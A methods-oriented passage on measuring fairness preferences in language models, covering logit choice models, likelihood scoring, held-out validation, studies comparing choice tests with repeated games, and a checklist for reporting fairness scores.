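According to Abels and colleagues, earlier studies of language models' preferences rarely tested consistency across settings or prediction in other strategic games.

### Allowing for errors

If agents never erred, a single answer could refute a rule. Since they do, economists assume that an agent attaches a utility to each option, adds a random error that changes from one decision to the next, and takes the option with the highest sum. This is called a random-utility model. For one convenient distribution of the errors, the probability of choosing option *a* is

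*P*(*a*) = exp(*U*(*a*)/*τ*) / Σ exp(*U*(*b*)/*τ*)

where exp(*z*) means *e* raised to the power *z*, the sum runs over all the options *b* on the menu, and *τ* measures noise. This is the logit rule, which Cook and colleagues also used for dictator offers. If one of two options is worth 1 more than the other, the agent takes it 88% of the time when *τ* is 0.5, 73% when *τ* is 1 and 62% when *τ* is 2. Errors become rarer as the options move further apart in value.

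Some errors don't depend on the value of the options, as when a model misreads the answer format. Researchers can account for these errors with a lapse rate, the probability that the agent picks an option at random.

### Scoring three rules on one menu

Suppose a researcher offers an agent the menu of Y, Z and W. Inequality aversion predicts Y, maximin predicts Z and efficiency predicts W. In 20 answers, the agent picks Z 15 times, W four times and Y once. In the simplest choice model, an agent following a rule picks the rule's option with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

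The likelihood of a rule is the probability it assigns to all 20 answers. Researchers use its logarithm so that they can add up the contributions of the individual answers. An answer that matches the rule contributes ln 0.8, or −0.223, and any other answer contributes ln 0.1, or −2.303. Maximin matches 15 of the 20 answers, so its log-likelihood is 15 × (−0.223) + 5 × (−2.303) = −14.9.

| Rule | Matching answers | Log-likelihood |
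|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 15 | −14.9 |
| Picks at random | – | −22.0 |
| Efficiency | 4 | −37.7 |
| Inequality aversion | 1 | −44.0 |

The answers are more than eight billion times as likely under maximin as under efficiency. This ratio is less impressive than it sounds because efficiency predicts the answers worse than random picking does. The answers are about 1,200 times as likely under maximin as under random picking.

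Researchers need many more answers when the agent's choices are noisier. If the agent follows maximin with these error rates, each answer adds about 1.5 on average to maximin's lead over either rival, so ten answers give a lead of about 15. If it chooses its preferred option only 40% of the time and each of the other two 30% of the time, the same lead requires about 500 answers.

These calculations assume that the answers are independent. Suppose the researcher used five wordings four times each, and all four W answers came from the same wording. The agent would then be following maximin under most wordings and efficiency under one, and the pooled figure of 75% would describe neither pattern. Researchers should therefore check each wording separately. Fish and colleagues did something like this for a test of patience and found that the score hardly changed across 36 variants of the prompt.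 But the dictator gifts in Einwiller and colleagues' study show that researchers can't assume this stability.

### Fitting a formula and predicting new menus

A researcher can also estimate how much weight the agent puts on each motive. In the Charness–Rabin formula, *δ* divides the agent's concern for the group between the poorest person and the total, and *λ* is the strength of that concern. The decider gets 10 under every option here, so only the group terms matter. Write *s* for *λ*/*τ*. The logit rule then gives

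ln(*P*(Z)/*P*(W)) = *s*(4*δ* − 2)

ln(*P*(Z)/*P*(Y)) = *s*(8 − 7*δ*)

The observed values are ln(15/4) = 1.32 and ln(15/1) = 2.71, so *δ* is 0.80 and *s* is 1.12. The estimate is fragile, because *δ* would be 0.87 if the agent had picked Y instead of W just once. The data also can't separate *λ* from *τ*, because an agent with a weak concern for others and very consistent choices gives the same answers as one with a strong concern and erratic choices.

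The fitted formula reproduces the shares of 75%, 20% and 5% exactly, which is unsurprising for a formula with two free numbers. The Fehr–Schmidt formula also reproduces them exactly if the researcher allows a negative *α*, meaning that the agent likes others to be ahead of it. The two fitted formulas give the same results for every menu that keeps the decider's payoff at 10 and makes at most one of the other people poorer than the decider. When both of the other people are poorer, the Charness–Rabin formula gives extra weight only to the poorest, while the Fehr–Schmidt formula weights them equally.

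The held-out menu should therefore be of that kind. Suppose the decider again gets 10 and chooses between giving the others 9 and 3 or giving them 5 each. The fitted Charness–Rabin formula predicts 5 each in 79% of answers, and the fitted Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts it in 10%. If the agent picks 5 each in 16 of 20 new answers, the log-likelihood is −10.0 for the Charness–Rabin formula and −37.7 for the Fehr–Schmidt formula, so only the Charness–Rabin formula predicts better than a coin toss, which scores −13.9.

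The researcher has to hold out whole menus. If she holds out random answers, the same menu will appear in both the training and test sets, and a formula that merely stored the shares for each menu would pass. Abels and colleagues kept all repetitions of a scenario in the same set. They also ran a version of their choice tests that removed any training menu with the same payoffs as a held-out menu.

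### How preferences, beliefs and mistakes trade off

Estimation is harder when the other player can act, because the agent's choice then also depends on what it expects the other player to do. Suppose two players in a public goods game each have 10 tokens in each of two rounds. Each token a player contributes returns 0.6 to that player, a net loss of 0.4, and 0.8 to the other player. The other player contributes a fixed amount in round 1 and copies the agent's round 1 contribution in round 2.

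A selfish agent that thinks ahead contributes in round 1, because it loses 0.4 per token now and gets back 0.8 later if the other player copies it. A selfish agent that considers only the current round contributes nothing. An agent that also considers only the current round, but puts more than a third of its weight on the other player's payoff, contributes. A contribution can therefore come from altruism or foresight, and a contribution of zero can come from a selfish agent that lacks foresight or doesn't expect the other player to copy it. Only the last round separates altruism from selfish foresight, because selfish agents stop contributing then and the altruist continues.

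Noise makes all of this worse. Stanley and colleagues simulated observers inferring a chooser's altruism from 24 choices. The correlation between the true and inferred values was 0.93 to 0.95 for fairly consistent choosers and 0.80 to 0.84 for erratic ones. To fit their human data, they also had to penalize large weights, because multiplying all the weights and the noise by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. If a researcher compares the weights of two models without fixing the scale, any difference may reflect how consistently the models choose.

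### Fifteen preference tests and three games

Abels and colleagues built a model that estimates preferences and mistakes together, and used it to check whether preferences measured in one setting predict choices in another. They value an outcome by

*U* = *w*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *g*|*X* − *Y*| + *eE*

where *X* is the agent's own payoff, *Y* is the other player's and *E* is a benefit to the environment. (They also divide by 10 to fix the units.) The weight on money is *w*, the weight on the payoff gap is *g* and the weight on the environment is *e*. The three weights, ignoring the sign of *g*, add up to 1, which fixes the scale. Altruism, *a*, runs from 0 for an agent that counts only its own money to 1 for one that counts only the other's. At 0.5 the agent values the total.

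Choices follow the logit rule with a lapse rate. For games with several rounds, the model adds three parameters: how much the agent discounts the future, how often it considers only the current round, and how strongly it tends to repeat its last action. Abels and colleagues estimate all of these at once, so uncertainty about the agent's foresight widens the range of plausible preferences.

They tested Google's Gemma 4, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, in versions with about 30 billion parameters. The three games were:

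- a public goods game like the one in the example above
- a collective-risk game, in which both players may lose part of their money if they contribute too little between them
- a common-pool game, in which both draw on a shared stock that can collapse

Each game lasted one to five rounds against a scripted partner. The prompt disclosed the partner's rule, so the researchers did not need to estimate the model's beliefs. They drew 500 scenarios per game and ran 100 of them ten times. Separately, the models answered 15 choice tests, including the Equality Equivalence Test. Ten of the tests were established and five were new, with 220 menus in all.

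Without any instructions about what to value, the models looked like different agents in the two settings.

| Weight | Choice tests | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism (*a*) | About 0.5 | Close to 0 |
| Payoff gap (*g*) | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Environment (*e*) | High | Much lower, often close to 0 |

On the choice tests, the models' choices depended on the total payoff and hardly at all on who received it. In the games, the models favored their own payoff. Planning for later rounds doesn't explain the difference, because in the final round of every game the models earned more for themselves than the choice tests predicted. Some games still ended well for the partner, but that is weak evidence of altruism. In the collective-risk game, for example, a selfish player who contributes to avoid a loss also protects the partner's money.

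The difference in partners may explain part of the gap. The recipient in the choice tests is passive, while the partner in the games follows a stated rule, and a model may give less weight to the earnings of something that behaves like a script. The study can't separate this effect from the effect of changing the game.

Cook and colleagues may have estimated much larger gap weights partly because their formula has no separate term for altruism. Stanley and colleagues point out that without such a term, concern for others shows up as inequality aversion.

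The formula that Abels and colleagues use has its own limitation, since it can't represent spite. In the formula, the value to the agent of another token for the partner is *wa* − *g* when the agent is behind and *wa* + *g* when it is ahead. For a spiteful agent, both would have to be negative, which is impossible because *a* can't be below zero. Fitting the formula to such an agent would probably give *a* and *g* near zero, making the agent look selfish.

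To check the method, Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 personas, such as one that cares only about equality. The estimates broadly matched the instructions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games and 0.83 on the choice tests. Models told to care only about a smaller gap had an average gap weight of 0.98 in the games, so the near-zero weights without a persona are unlikely to come from a method that can't detect inequality aversion. The choice tests were less accurate on the environment. Models told to ignore it still received an average weight of 0.21, so part of the high environmental weight may come from the tests themselves. The games also didn't distinguish personas meant to put a third of their weight on money from those meant to put half on it, and estimated about 0.48 for both.

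The estimates predicted choices in held-out scenarios better than the persona's intended preferences did, even after the researchers refitted the mistakes. Without refitting, a model fitted to one game also usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as a benchmark agent that followed the persona's instructions perfectly. Fits from the collective-risk game transferred best to other games.

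This evidence is weaker than it appears. The benchmark assumes almost no error in choices, so any fitted noise gives the transferred model an advantage in predicting probabilities. The transfer results also average over personas, whose instructions stay the same from game to game, so they provide little evidence about whether a model without instructions has stable preferences. Each game and persona had only one wording, and the partners never adapted.

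The final validation of a fairness measure should include at least one game. Someone who fitted only the choice tests would have described these models as caring equally about both players, which is not how they played.

### Preferences that fail as incentives

Passing a held-out test is also weak evidence about other kinds of behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. They fitted a utility to each outcome using a rule closely related to the logit rule. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and outcome type.

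The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of three language models compared the two texts without knowing which outcome each was written for.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the text written under the first condition won |
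|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against none | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no detectable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Larger differences in utility did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing the essay. The appeal for effort helped in 25 of the combinations, so the models could write better when prompted to. The result for harmful outcomes also suggests that they took the stated consequences into account.

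None of the outcomes was a division of money between players, so the study doesn't test fairness directly. A builder could adapt it by making the prize either an equal or an unequal payment to two strangers. Suppose a model always picks the equal split on menus but writes no better when the prize is an equal split. Its menu score still describes how it chooses between divisions, but gives no reason to expect that it will work harder to bring about a fair one.

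### What a fairness report should state

Much of the disagreement between fairness studies comes from details that their headline scores leave out. The GUIDE-LLM checklist, reproduced in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), asks behavioural scientists to describe how they used language models, and to complete the relevant items for each model if they used several for different purposes. Reporting a fairness score requires some additional items.

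| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Notion | The rule that earns the highest score, and the other rules that would earn the same |
| Game | The full payoffs, the agent's role, what the other player could do, and where the money came from |
| Partner | Person, AI or copy, and who benefits from the partner's payoff |
| Stakes | The amounts, the range tested, and whether anyone received real money |
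| Wording | The number of wordings, the spread of scores between them, and any system prompt |
| Model version | Exact identifier, reasoning setting, sampling settings and dates of the queries |
| Baseline | The human group and its instructions, and the scores of a selfish agent and one that picks at random |

The dates matter because providers change the models they host, so *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) lists each model's exact identifier, reasoning configuration and query dates, and treats the saved answers as the reference for its figures. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that independent teams run the same specification on other model families and later versions, and that researchers flag the findings that most need this check. It also recommends that researchers keep observed behaviour separate from what they infer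 from it. Under that standard, a report would say that a model "chose the division that was best for the poorest person in 15 of 20 answers", not that it "cares about the poor".

For the first item, the table below shows which notions each test separates (middle column) and which it does not. A builder can choose tests until at least one of them separates each pair of notions on the list.

| Test | Separates | Still confuses |
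|---|---|---|
| Dictator game with a multiplier | Self-interest, equal payoffs, giving half, greatest total | Equal payoffs and maximin |
| Three-person menu with a fixed payoff for the decider | Inequality aversion, maximin, greatest total | Inequality aversion and spite |
| Spectator told why one worker earned more | Equal shares, shares by output, by choice and by performance | A strong and a weak commitment to the same ideal |
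| Dictator game with an option to take | Equal payoffs and choosing the middle of the range | Equal payoffs and maximin |
| Responder committed to accepting small offers | Fear of rejection and other reasons to give | Equal payoffs and giving half |
| Impunity game | Refusing on principle and refusing to change the payoffs | Spite and dislike of being behind |
| Paying to destroy money when ahead | Spite and inequality aversion | Spite and a wish for the largest lead |
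| Observer who can punish or compensate | Inequality aversion, maximin, spite | Enforcing a norm and punishing any unequal split, unless the price varies |
| Same offer, chosen or rolled | Concern for payoffs and for intentions | Spite and dislike of being behind |
| Same division, different partner | Equal treatment and favouring people or copies | Deference to people and a belief that AIs need less, unless the prompt says who benefits |
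| Mediator in a bargaining problem, with varied caps and fallbacks | Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian, utilitarian, half each | Kalai–Smorodinsky and close relatives such as the area monotonic solution |
| Role swap | A settled notion and a self-serving one | Picking a convenient notion and plain greed, unless one problem is symmetric |
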